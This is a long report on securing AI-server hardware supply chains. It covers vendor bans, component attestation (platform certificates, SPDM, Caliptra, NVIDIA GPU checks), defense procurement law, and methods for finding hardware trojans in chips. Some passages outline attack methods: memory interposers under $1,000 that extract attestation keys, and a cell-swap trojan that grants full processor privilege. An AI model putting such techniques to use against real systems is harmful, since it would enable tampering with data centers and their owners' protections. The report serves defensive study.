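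Transceivers may deserve even more scrutiny. The research firm LightCounting ranked China's Innolight first, the American company Coherent second and China's Eoptolink third among transceiver makers for 2024. A large AI cluster needs many thousands of these modules. All the traffic on a link passes through the module, which contains a small processor with its own firmware. Encryption would protect the data, but altered firmware could still make links fail at a chosen moment. Neither section 889 nor section 5949 names Innolight or Eoptolink. Much of the signal processing inside their modules takes place on chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. A buyer who knows that a transceiver is Chinese therefore knows who assembled it and probably who wrote some of its firmware, but not who made all of its parts.

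Taiwanese companies assemble about 90% of the world's AI servers by a common estimate, and Foxconn puts its own share at around 40%. They do much of this work outside Taiwan. Foxconn has expanded in Mexico, which along with Taiwan now supplies most of the servers that the United States imports. In April 2025 NVIDIA announced plans to build supercomputers with Foxconn in Houston and with Wistron in Fort Worth. The plans were part of a goal to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States with its partners within four years. Supermicro, which moved production out of China after Bloomberg's first article, assembles servers in California, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

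### The case for bans

A government can force a company to do things its managers would not choose to do. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Australia gave the risk of such orders as its reason for excluding suppliers from 5G networks in August 2018. Lawyers hired by Huawei argued that the Chinese law does not require manufacturers to install back doors. They may be right, but a company would have difficulty defending that reading against the security services in a Chinese court.

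Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning of them. The authorities may therefore know about a flaw in a Chinese switch before its foreign owners can fix it. This is a more practical danger than an added chip, and it requires no change to the product.

Supporters of bans also argue that inspection cannot establish that equipment is safe. The Banbury center had the source code, the company's cooperation and years to work, yet its board could offer only limited assurance. A switch maker also supplies firmware for years after the sale, so an update could suddenly make a safe product dangerous, and the company's honest record proves little about what it might do in a war.

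### The case against them

A vendor ban does not protect buyers from interdiction, and the NSA had tools for compromising both American and Chinese brands. Bloomberg's allegations concerned an American server brand, so section 889 would not have stopped the attack Bloomberg described. The pagers that exploded in Lebanon carried a Taiwanese brand.

In the best-documented case of a spy agency controlling a manufacturer, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the purchase in 2020. The agencies rigged the machines so that they could read the messages of many of the governments that bought them. Those governments had chosen a supplier in a neutral country. A company's nationality helps show who could pressure it, but not who already owns or influences it.

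Parts also cross so many borders that a national label is of little use. A buyer who avoids goods shipped from China may still get transceivers from the Thai factories of Innolight, a Chinese company, and one who avoids Chinese companies may get Korean memory made in Wuxi, China. A strict ban on both Chinese companies and goods shipped from China would remove a large part of the world's supply of boards and transceivers, which could push buyers toward the gray market.

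Excluding suppliers can also make the remaining ones more attractive targets. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, designs roughly 70% of the world's BMC chips, and TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Neither company is likely to cooperate with Chinese intelligence, but a spy working at either one could reach far more servers than a spy at a smaller supplier.

The FCC estimated that removing and replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment in American phone networks, most of them small, would cost nearly $5 billion. Congress provided $1.9 billion in 2020 and agreed to cover the remaining $3.08 billion only in December 2024.

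Bans make most sense for complete devices whose makers control the firmware for years, such as switches and routers. Banning these can be reasonable even without proof of an implant, because the danger is the supplier's continuing access. The argument is much weaker for simple parts that contain no firmware and that a buyer can test. By this standard, the American rules are an odd fit for AI data centers, because they will soon exclude a voltage regulator made by SMIC from federal purchases but not Chinese transceivers.

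### Moving final assembly

The move from China to Mexico or Texas removes some opportunities for tampering. A government with authority over the last factory could alter many finished servers and direct them to particular customers. If the factory is in Texas, the Chinese government loses this direct authority, and American officials can inspect the site and prosecute people who break the law. The finished rack also travels a shorter distance, which leaves less time to intercept it.

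However, the new factory still solders or plugs in parts that other companies made elsewhere. Its tests would not normally reveal a trojan in a GPU or altered firmware in a transceiver, because they only check that the server works. A server can be accurately labeled "Made in Mexico" even if its circuit boards came from Huizhou, since customs rules generally define a product's origin as the last country where it was substantially changed.

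Splitting the work between countries can add journeys. A GPU made in Arizona and packaged in Taiwan crosses the Pacific twice before it reaches a server in Houston. Rewiring the GPU in transit is impractical, but someone could swap a memory module or rewrite a network card's firmware on the way to the assembler. Small parts also attract less attention than a finished rack. An assembler in any country can reduce this danger by checking each part's identity and installing fresh, signed firmware before shipping the server.

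## Provenance records and component attestation, from 2018

The Pentagon started the Trusted Foundry program in 2004, long before Congress banned any Chinese supplier. It tried to secure its chips by paying for an American factory it could trust, beginning with a contract for IBM. According to GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), the program based trust on an assessment of the people and processes behind each chip, from design to distribution. The Pentagon later accredited other companies, whose staff and buildings needed security clearances. By August 2014 the Pentagon had 64 trusted suppliers, but only IBM offered the leading-edge chips it wanted.

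IBM handed its chip factories to the foreign-owned company GlobalFoundries in 2015. Two years later, the program's only trusted factory could not make chips more advanced than the 32-nanometer generation (Merritt, 2017, *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*). In 2018, GlobalFoundries decided not to develop anything below 12 nanometers. Leading-edge factories cost billions of dollars, and the Pentagon was too small a customer to change that decision. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, by comparison, use a 4-nanometer-class process from TSMC.

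*A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) reports that the Pentagon signed a new ten-year contract with GlobalFoundries in 2023 for chips made at 12 nanometers and larger, and in 2024 awarded Intel $3 billion to make more advanced ones. Under a 2025 instruction, officials are also to base decisions about chips on evidence, particularly when no trusted supplier is available. Commercial buyers of AI servers already lacked a trusted supplier. They cannot choose the foundry, so they have to look for evidence in the delivered machine.

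### One server, from factory to data center

A platform certificate is a signed file in which a computer's maker lists the machine's model, serial number and main components. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, published the format in 2018. The certificate also identifies the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with a secret key that is designed never to leave the chip. This ties the list to one particular machine, which a serial number sticker cannot do because people can remove it, as the smugglers did with a hair dryer.

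Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and MITRE tested the idea with several manufacturers. The result was NIST's practice guide SP 1800-34, whose second volume is by Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*. One of their machines was an HPE ProLiant DL360 server. For a server of this kind, the process works as follows:

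1. The TPM's maker puts a key pair in the chip and signs a certificate for the public key.
2. The server's maker assembles the machine and records its components. It signs a platform certificate that contains this list and refers to the TPM's certificate.
3. The server reaches the buyer through a route the buyer cannot verify, such as a reseller. Before installing it, an administrator runs software that checks the maker's signature on the platform certificate.
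4. The software sends the TPM a challenge that only the holder of the secret key can answer. A fraudster can copy the certificate to another machine, but should not be able to copy the key.
5. The software takes an inventory of the parts in the server and compares it with the signed list. If someone has exchanged a drive for one with a different serial number, the check fails.
6. Once the server is in use, the buyer's tools repeat the comparison and check the firmware, and they alert the security staff to any change.

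Diamond and colleagues illustrate the need for provenance records with an imaginary company that buys replacement servers from a familiar reseller. The servers run 25% slower than the old ones and contact foreign addresses, and an investigation finds counterfeit parts and malware. In their sample calculation, which uses invented numbers, demanding better provenance information reduces the impact by 20%, while changing suppliers reduces it by 80%. This suggests that they did not see provenance records as a complete defense.

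The project covered only checks that a customer can perform electronically, and some of the tools were prototypes. The equipment included laptops, servers and Seagate hard drives, but no AI accelerators or network switches. The NSA had once opened equipment shipments to add beacons, and it supplied one of the project's verification tools.

### Built-in keys and the SPDM protocol

The comparison in step 5 is only as reliable as the inventory. Someone who replaces a part can often write the old part's serial number into the new one, and the inventory will still match. A part with its own secret key is much harder to imitate.

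One common way to create these keys is called DICE, short for Device Identifier Composition Engine. When the part starts, a small piece of unchangeable code calculates the hash of the firmware it is about to run. It combines this hash with a secret unique to the chip:

*K* = *f*(*S*, *H*(*F*))

Here *S* is the secret, *F* is the firmware, *H* is the hash function and *f* is a function that is impractical to reverse. The chip uses the result, *K*, to create a signing key, then blocks access to *S* before the firmware starts. Altering the firmware changes *K* completely, so the part can no longer sign with its old key. An attacker who controls the firmware therefore cannot pose as a clean version of the same part.

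In 2019, the standards organization DMTF published the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which provides a common way to verify parts from different makers. A server's BMC or main processor uses SPDM to request a component's certificates and check that they lead back to the manufacturer. It then sends a random number for the component to sign, so that an impostor cannot replay an old response. Finally, it can request signed measurements, which are mostly hashes of the component's firmware and settings.

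A correct answer proves that something holding the certified key took part in the exchange, but an impostor could have forwarded the question to a genuine part elsewhere. Later versions of SPDM can also set up an encrypted session between the two ends, which prevents an interposer from reading or changing what they send through it. This protects only the traffic that designers choose to encrypt.

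### Caliptra and NVIDIA's GPU checks

All these reports depend on a root of trust, the circuit and code that hold the chip's secret and make the first measurement. If its measurements are false, the buyer has nothing else in the machine to check them against. Most roots of trust have been proprietary. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design that a chip company can build into a processor or GPU. It stores the secret that identifies the chip, measures the firmware and signs the reports.

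Outsiders can read Caliptra's source code and look for mistakes or hidden functions, but they cannot easily confirm that a finished chip contains the same circuits. A foundry could alter Caliptra like any other part of the layout, and the altered version could still produce valid signatures. Publishing the source code is therefore much more useful against a careless or dishonest designer than against a dishonest foundry.

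NVIDIA has offered attestation for its data center GPUs since the H100. The company certifies each GPU's built-in key and publishes reference values for the firmware and configuration. The customer's software compares the GPU's signed report with these values and checks that NVIDIA has not revoked the key's certificate. NVIDIA also has an online service for this comparison. NVIDIA's software can also check the NVLink switches in eight-GPU H100 servers.

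Attestation is a strong test for some kinds of fraud. A cheaper model with a false label would fail because it has the wrong certificate. A non-working replica, like those in the Supermicro smuggling case, could not respond at all. A worn-out GPU sold as new would pass, since it is a real NVIDIA GPU. A GPU with a trojan would probably pass too, because NVIDIA would have certified its key without knowing about the change.

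The buyer also has to trust NVIDIA, which certifies the keys and supplies the reference values. This is reasonable for a customer who worries about smugglers or dishonest resellers, but attestation doesn't address the concerns of the Chinese regulators who suspect NVIDIA itself.

### Parts lists and factory services

A hardware bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product and, ideally, the companies that made them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a framework for such lists in September 2023, so that suppliers would describe their parts consistently. A buyer could use such a list to find out which servers contain a chip from SMIC before the federal ban takes effect in 2027. These lists often describe a product model, while a platform certificate describes a single machine. The list is also a supplier's statement, and it does not prove which parts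 are in a particular machine.

Some companies offer to create the list by scanning the machine. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026), a sales document for military customers, advertises automatic inventories of hardware and firmware, including GPUs and network devices. The product compares firmware with a database of more than 15 million known good images, which could expose altered code that a maker's own tools overlook. However, a scan can find only parts that respond to software, so the supplier would have to list any others, such as a voltage regulator with no digital connection.

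Server makers sell services that check delivered machines against their own factory records. Dell's Secured Component Verification compares a server with a signed inventory from the factory. HPE has a similar tool for its platform certificates, and Intel's Transparent Supply Chain program provided records for machines from Intel and Lenovo in the NIST project. These services should catch a reseller who replaces good memory with cheap memory, unless the reseller also copies the serial numbers.

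The table shows roughly how much attestation can verify about each part of an AI system. Support varies by product model, so a buyer has to ask about each one.

| Part | What it can usually prove | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA data center GPU, H100 or later | Identity and firmware, signed with a built-in key | The board around the chip |
| NVLink switch | Identity and firmware on supported systems | Connectors and wiring |
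| Network card | Identity and firmware on newer models with SPDM | Older models may give only a serial number |
| Network switch | Firmware and software, if it has a TPM or similar chip | Plug-in modules and the circuit board |
| Drive | Identity and firmware on some models | Many others give only a serial number |
| Memory module | Nothing beyond a stored serial number | Whether someone copied the number |
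| Power supply | Usually a serial number and firmware version | Whether either is true |
| Optical transceiver | A serial number, sometimes with a maker's code | Counterfeiters can copy both |
| Passive copper cable | At most a serial number in the plug | Whether anyone altered the cable |

The IETF, which sets many internet standards, describes how an operator can remotely verify the firmware and software on a switch or other network device that has a TPM (IETF, 2024). This could reveal altered firmware, but it would not reveal a listening device in one of the switch's sockets.

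Attestation coverage is best for the most expensive chips. In a DGX GB300 rack, the GPUs, CPUs, network adapters and NVLink switches are complex enough to hold keys and sign reports. The power supply units generally offer weaker proof, and the thousands of copper cables that connect the GPUs offer almost none. An attacker who knows this would choose a power supply or a transceiver. Those parts give less control than a GPU, but a tampered power supply can still shut down part of the rack.

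### Implants and mistakes that attestation misses

Hudson's replacement resistor has no key or serial number and can't respond to an attestation request, so the implant would not change the server's component inventory. Even a BMC that measures its firmware might miss the attack, because many checks leave out the settings area that Hudson used. The buyer would need to physically inspect the server to find the part.

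A genuine security chip can sign a false report about the firmware on its machine. In 2018 Jeremy Boone of NCC Group demonstrated TPM Genie, an interposer for the link between a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) and the rest of the computer. The TPM receives hashes of the firmware over that link rather than reading the firmware itself, and the interposer could replace them with the hashes of clean firmware. The TPM then signed the false hashes with its genuine key. One reason to build a root of trust such as Caliptra into the main processor is that it removes this exposed link.

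Signed factory records have a different weakness, because the signature proves only who made the record and that nobody has changed it since. If a supplier delivers motherboards with an extra chip and the server maker does not notice, the maker will record the boards' serial numbers and sign the certificate as usual, and every server will pass the buyer's test. Platform certificates are therefore better at detecting interdiction and dishonest resellers than seeding, and they would not help much against the factory attack that Bloomberg alleged.

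Diamond and colleagues note that customers can also create their own records as a baseline for later checks. This helps detect parts swapped after the baseline is recorded, but a customer who records an already altered server will treat the alteration as normal. Legitimate repairs can also cause checks to fail, because a replacement part makes the server differ from its certificate until someone signs an update. Staff who often see checks fail after routine repairs may start to ignore the failures.

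The signing keys also need protection. Extortionists broke into the computer maker MSI and in 2023 leaked private keys for signing its firmware. Someone who stole a maker's key for signing platform certificates could issue a convincing record for any collection of parts. The maker can revoke the key if it discovers the theft, but it may then have to reissue the records of thousands of legitimate machines.

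### The memory interposers of 2025

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that encrypt a customer's data in memory so that even the server's owner cannot read it. The customer first asks the processor for an attestation, a signed report that the protection is active. In the fall of 2025, academic researchers in three projects showed that they could defeat this system by tapping the server's memory with an interposer placed between the processor and a memory module.

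Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer circuit board that cost less than $50 to build and worked on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. The board behaved normally while the server started and tested its memory, then began redirecting some of the processor's requests to other addresses. This let the researchers read protected data on Intel machines and make a compromised AMD system pass attestation.

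WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, observed memory traffic without altering it. The encryption in these servers turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value every time, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. The team used this pattern to recover the secret key with which an Intel server signs its attestation reports. The equipment, much of it secondhand, cost under $1,000.

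TEE.fail, by researchers from the same universities and a company called Synkhronix, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attack again cost less than $1,000. The team extracted keys from newer Intel and AMD systems and used them to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on the server's CPU as well as its GPU. A dishonest operator could convince a customer that an AI job was fully protected when it was not. The attack did not extract the GPU's own key. The GPU's working memory is inside its package, where this kind of interposer cannot reach it.

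Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand an attacker with this kind of physical access, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix for TEE.fail. NVIDIA said that physical security, together with the processor's protections, reduced the risk. These replies are consistent with the companies' published limits. But customers often buy confidential computing because they do not want to trust the data center's operator, who has physical access to the hardware.

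The results apply less directly to supply-chain tampering. The researchers controlled the machine's software as well as its hardware, while someone who adds an interposer during shipping would still have to get software onto the server. The listening equipment was also bulky, though a government could make it smaller and might hide it in a memory module, which has no key of its own.

The theft of a signing key is the more serious result for a buyer who relies on attestation. An attacker can buy one server, take it apart at leisure and recover its key. Another machine can then sign reports with it until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) listed protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers as an open problem. The paper drew on a workshop held in August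 2024, before any of these attacks. It also proposed encrypted links between AI chips, which could help verify which chips a cluster contains.

### Adoption in 2026

Large cloud companies already check many of their components this way. At a NIST event on chip traceability in January 2026, speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic, but need chip makers to install the keys and publish the records (Andersen, Eilertson et al., 2026, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*). An IBM speaker there described using production-line data to detect tampering without destroying the chip, which could add evidence from a stage that a platform certificate does not cover.

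NIST has also been drafting a framework for linking the records of different manufacturers. Each company would record what it made and refer to the records of the parts it used, so a buyer could trace a server back through several suppliers. This would make it harder to insert a part with no recorded history, but it would not show whether a supplier's records were accurate. Suppliers may also be reluctant to reveal whom they buy from.

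Smaller manufacturers have also started using platform certificates. ZPE Systems' *How to Validate the Platform Certificate* (2024) gives customers commands for retrieving the certificate from a device's TPM and checking that ZPE issued it. In 2023, the NSA recommended that government departments run acceptance tests on servers and other computers. But a certificate helps only if someone checks it, and a company installing thousands of servers needs to automate the check and decide what to do with machines that fail.

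### Section 1513

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the Defense Department's AI systems. The framework must cover supply-chain risks "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning", as well as deliberate tampering and theft. Contractors that develop, deploy, store or host these systems will have to follow it once the department writes it into its purchasing rules.

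The text is less clear about servers and chips. It defines the covered technology as an AI system and "all associated components" involved in its development and deployment, and lists source code, model weights, methods, data and evaluation software as examples. Eclypsium tells customers in a sales document that the law covers underlying hardware and firmware, but the definition names neither. Eclypsium's reading is plausible, since the list is not exhaustive and "counterfeit parts" most naturally means hardware. But the Pentagon could also write a framework that deals almost entirely with software.

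Section 1513 does not mention platform certificates, SPDM or hardware bills of materials. It requires the department to build on existing standards, including the NIST series that contains much of its security guidance, and to match the requirements to the risk, with the strictest rules for the most capable AI systems. The department must also weigh the benefits of security measures against how much they would slow AI development, which gives a contractor grounds to argue against expensive hardware checks.

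Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework, only a June 16, 2026 deadline for a progress report. The framework is meant to extend CMMC, the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program for contractors, which took years to come into effect. *AI Framework for CMMC*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate, reports that the framework still had no implementation date after the June deadline, and that the Pentagon had suspended CMMC's move to mandatory outside assessments.

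Other measures from the same period set goals but did not prescribe a hardware test. The same act called for a report on AI security threats and defenses by August 31, 2026, according to a summary of the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. Eclypsium also cites a June 2026 presidential memorandum that aims to prevent any company or foreign adversary from disabling or modifying a military AI system without permission. A buyer who wants signed component records for a new AI cluster therefore still has to negotiate them with the supplier, preferably before placing the order.

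## Finding altered circuits inside a finished chip, 2007 to 2026

Attestation can prove that a GPU holds a genuine NVIDIA key, but a foundry could add a trojan without touching the key. To find the trojan, an inspector has to examine the circuits. The inspector can strip the chip down, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design, but this destroys the chip. Or the inspector can leave the chip intact, measure its power use, timing or emissions while it runs, and compare the results with those from a golden sample, a chip known to be free of trojans.

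### The Red Team vs. Blue Team study, 2023

Most logic in a modern chip consists of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. The designer's software arranges them in rows and puts filler cells, which contain no logic, in the gaps. The finished layout file gives the type and position of every cell, so an inspector who has the file can compare each one with a picture of the chip.

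Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested a way to find altered circuits on four real chips, made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers. Team member Thorben Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the team had the layout files. The chips were already finished, so Moos altered the files instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains. He made ten changes per chip at random positions. In four places, the altered file showed filler where the chip had a logic cell, imitating a cell added by the foundry. In the other six, it showed a different type of cell from the one on the chip.

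His colleagues then looked for the changes without knowing where they were:

1. They milled away most of the silicon from the back of the chip and etched off the rest, which exposed the lowest layer from below.
2. A scanning electron microscope photographed this layer in small tiles, and software stitched the tiles together. The picture of the 65-nanometer chip has 4,225 of them.
3. Software lined up the picture with the layout file and cut out each cell.
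4. To find added cells, the software looked for vias in places where the file showed filler. Vias are tiny vertical connections, visible as bright dots, and filler cells have none.
5. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another of the same type on the same chip.

Because the last step used the chip as its own reference, the team needed the layout but not a golden sample. The table gives Puschner and colleagues' results.

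| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. Dust and debris caused 161 of them. On the 28-nanometer chip, a single hair could hide a row of cells, so a clean room would have helped. The software took another two to five hours per chip.

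This is strong evidence that a laboratory with the layout can find added cells in a small chip. It is weaker evidence that the laboratory could catch a skilled attacker, who would not choose changes at random. The pictures also covered only the lowest layer, so they would not reveal a change to the wiring above it. *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, by Harris, Larson and colleagues, describes a way to check the wiring, using commercial design software to compare the connections in a layout recovered by microscope with those in another layout. They had to adapt the software because it normally works on layouts that include transistors, which the recovered layout lacks.

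### Cells that look alike

In March 2026, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalyzed the same pictures. They wanted to know whether the missed changes were due to poor images or to cells that really do look the same. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias. Their score for two cell types is

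*s* = 1 − *m*/*n*

where *n* is the total number of vias in both cells and *m* is the number that line up. Two cells with 16 vias between them, of which 12 line up, score 0.25. A score of 0 means that the patterns are identical.

This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometer chip, but on the 65-nanometer chip they rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software misclassified bright specks as vias. An inspector would therefore want both methods available.

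Some cells with different functions had identical via patterns, so this method could not tell them apart. The 28-nanometer library had five such pairs, and the 90- and 40-nanometer libraries had one each. Most pairs had opposite functions, such as an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0, and a buffer, which passes the signal unchanged.

Dorschel and colleagues used pairs like these to design a trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, and required no new wiring. The team did not manufacture the altered chips. A test that attempted a forbidden operation would expose the trojan at once, and a version with a secret trigger would need many more swaps.

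The designer can prevent this attack by not using the look-alike cells. Excluding nine cell types from the 28-nanometer design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The foundry could still insert those cells, but they would no longer match anything in the layout.

It is less clear whether newer chips are harder to inspect. The average score was between 0.63 and 0.65 for the three older libraries but only 0.5 for the 28-nanometer one, and Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue. But they studied only one library per generation, and an earlier study they cite found no identical patterns in a 55-nanometer library.

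### From a test chip to a GPU

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs have 208 billion transistors on two dies (separate pieces of silicon), each about 800 square millimeters. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours to photograph the 0.96-square-millimeter region they examined on their 28-nanometer chip. At that speed, one microscope would need almost seven years to photograph the two GPU dies. The GPU's features are also much smaller. If each pixel had to be half as wide, there would be four times as many, and the job would take about 27 years.

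An inspector could use several microscopes, or faster ones with many electron beams. The inspector could also photograph only the most sensitive circuits, such as those that control access to memory. If these took up 1% of the area, the work would take about 100 days instead of 27 years. But only the designer knows where these circuits are, and an attacker might put the trojan somewhere else.

Larger chips would also produce more false alarms. The 28-nanometer chip produced 360 from about 1.5 million cells. At the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000, and an analyst would have to look at each one.

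The inspector would also have to take apart the memory beside the GPU, which in a B300 consists of eight stacks of twelve chips each. NVIDIA buys this memory from other companies, so it may not have the layouts either. But memory chips consist largely of repeated blocks, which should make one that differs easier to notice.

Imaging a GPU destroys a product worth tens of thousands of dollars, but the result can apply to many other chips. A trojan in the foundry's masks appears in every chip made with them, so one clean chip is good evidence that others from the same masks are clean too. A large order may include chips from different masks, because a foundry can use several sets for a popular product.

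Methods that leave the chip intact cannot yet replace electron microscopes. Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray imaging can show fine detail if the laboratory has a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. Infrared light can pass through silicon, but the images are too coarse to show such small features. Dopant trojans are hard to find even with electron microscopes, because the special techniques that reveal them would be very expensive to use on a whole chip.

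### Power fingerprints, 2007

Any working chip gives off unintended signals, such as changes in its power use, heat and radio emissions. Security researchers call these side channels, and attackers have long used them to steal encryption keys. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) used them to look for trojans, since extra circuits should draw extra power.

In this method, an inspector measures a few chips from a batch while they run a fixed set of operations and combines the results into a fingerprint. The inspector then takes these chips apart to confirm that they are clean, which makes them golden samples. Every other chip runs the same operations, and the inspector rejects any whose measurements don't fit the fingerprint. The method still relies on destructive imaging, but only for a few chips.

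The main difficulty is that no two clean chips are exactly alike. Transistors vary slightly in size and in the amount of dopant they contain, so some chips draw more power than others. The power a chip draws at time *t* is roughly

*P*(*t*) = *M*(*t*) + *V*(*t*) + *N*(*t*) + *T*(*t*)

Here *M* is the average for clean chips, *V* is this chip's deviation from that average, *N* is measurement noise and *T* is the trojan's contribution. Repeating the measurement many times averages out *N* but not *V*, which is the same every time.

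Suppose the power use of clean chips has a standard deviation of 5%, and a trojan adds 0.1%. Even with perfectly precise equipment, an inspector who sets the limit so that 1% of clean chips fail would reject only about 1.05% of the altered ones.

Agrawal and colleagues addressed this problem with a statistical technique, the Karhunen–Loève expansion. Manufacturing variation tends to affect a chip's power use in a few characteristic patterns. For example, a chip with leaky transistors draws more power throughout. The technique identifies these patterns in the clean chips, so the inspector can ignore them and look for a trojan in what remains. In simulations, the technique detected trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Agrawal and colleagues warned that finding even smaller ones in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to design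 chips differently.

In a GPU with 208 billion transistors, one ten-thousandth of the chip is about 21 million transistors, enough for thousands of trojans the size of the 959-gate back door in the Illinois processor. Measuring one region of the chip at a time, for example with a small antenna held just above it, would improve the odds of finding a trojan. Timing measurements are another option, because a trojan connected to a wire slightly delays the signal on it, but manufacturing variation also affects delays.

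An attacker can also design the trojan to avoid these tests. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, built one that cuts off its own power supply until it is triggered. They showed that it could escape advanced fingerprinting before then.

### Power screening with machine learning, 2026

Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) propose measuring a chip's power consumption as a quick check between ordinary testing and laboratory analysis in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*. A company would screen every incoming chip this way and send only the suspicious ones for X-rays or dissection. Their January 2026 test used an Atmel XMEGA128D4, a simple microcontroller of the kind that might monitor a drone's battery.

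The chip encrypted short blocks of data while a ChipWhisperer-Lite, an inexpensive measuring board, recorded the chip's power use. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings, all of the clean chip, and then tested it on 2,000 recordings of the chip running an altered program. The network flagged 93.2% of the altered recordings with the false-alarm rate set at 1%, and 97.1% at 5%.

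They also tested each of the four alterations on its own, with 1,000 recordings of each. The table shows the results at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Alteration | Recordings flagged |
|---|---|
| Extra calculation when the data starts with a certain byte | 100% |
| Added delay after the encryption | 99.8% |
| One flipped bit in the encrypted output | 52.6% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret | 0% |

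The zero is unsurprising, because nobody sent the hidden command during the test. A power measurement can reveal only circuits or code that affect the chip during the measurement. The perfect score is harder to interpret, because random data would start with the chosen byte only once in 256 times. Either the researchers supplied that byte or something else revealed the altered program. A real inspector would not know which byte to send. The flipped bit was hard to detect from power use, but an ordinary test that compares the output with the correct answer would catch it.

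All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the experiment left out the variation between chips that makes fingerprinting difficult. The alterations were in the chip's firmware. The experiment is reasonable evidence that power use can reveal altered firmware on a simple chip, but it provides little evidence about hardware trojans or, despite the paper's title, about screening at scale. Thummala and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test more devices and sessions.

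The paper also describes the method as needing no trusted reference hardware, but its first step is to record chips already known to be authentic. The results apply to one chip model running one program. A firmware update may require new recordings, in which case a data center that updates its GPUs several times a year would have to keep repeating them. A GPU is also harder to measure, because it draws over a kilowatt and the capacitors around it smooth out the rapid changes that a small trojan would cause.

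### Sensors and split manufacturing

A designer can make trojans easier to detect by adding sensors to the chip. One type is the ring oscillator, a loop of inverters whose signal keeps switching between 0 and 1. A nearby trojan draws current, which lowers the local voltage and slows the oscillator. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, tested a network of these sensors on a 28-nanometer process. The sensors separated all the clean devices from those with a trojan, without having to trigger the trojan. However, the test used only one standard trojan design.

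Forte, Bao and Srivastava proposed detecting trojans with the temperature sensors that many chips already have. When a trojan activates, it changes how much heat the chip produces, so software could look for unexpected readings while the chip is in use. The method would suit a GPU that is already installed, but they tested it only in simulation. A dishonest foundry could also alter the sensors, since it makes them.

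Chip designers use split manufacturing to keep the foundry from understanding a design. The foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a second, trusted factory adds the upper wiring. The foundry cannot see how all the parts connect, so it has trouble finding the right place for a trojan. It may still guess some connections, because design software tends to put connected cells close together. It can also sabotage the chip without understanding it, for example by making the transistors wear out early.

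Someone could also swap the half-finished wafers while they travel between the factories. *Secure One-Time Wafer Identification in Split Manufacturing*, a patent document, proposes checking the wafers' identity with measurements that factories already take during production. For AI chips, the main obstacle is finding a second factory that can add very fine wiring to another company's wafers. No major AI chip appears to use split manufacturing.

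### IBM's use of production-line data

Foundries photograph and measure wafers throughout production to catch defects. Effendi Leobandung of IBM, who spoke at the same NIST event as Andersen and colleagues, described how this data could reveal tampering. Inspectors see each layer before the next one covers it, so they don't need to destroy the chip.

NIST's summary of the talk gives no test results, but an earlier IBM patent application, *Inspection and Identification to Enable Secure Chip Processing* (Leobandung and Haensch, 2020), describes a similar system in more detail. An electron microscope scans every chip on the wafer after each major patterning step and compares it with the original design. An outside party controls the microscope, and the factory removes any wafer that does not match.

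A dishonest factory might show the inspector one wafer and deliver another. To prevent this, a second tool damages between 10 and 1,000 randomly chosen bits in a small memory block on each chip. The pattern of failed bits identifies the chip. This pattern shows up only in electrical tests after production, so the factory should not be able to copy it onto a substitute.

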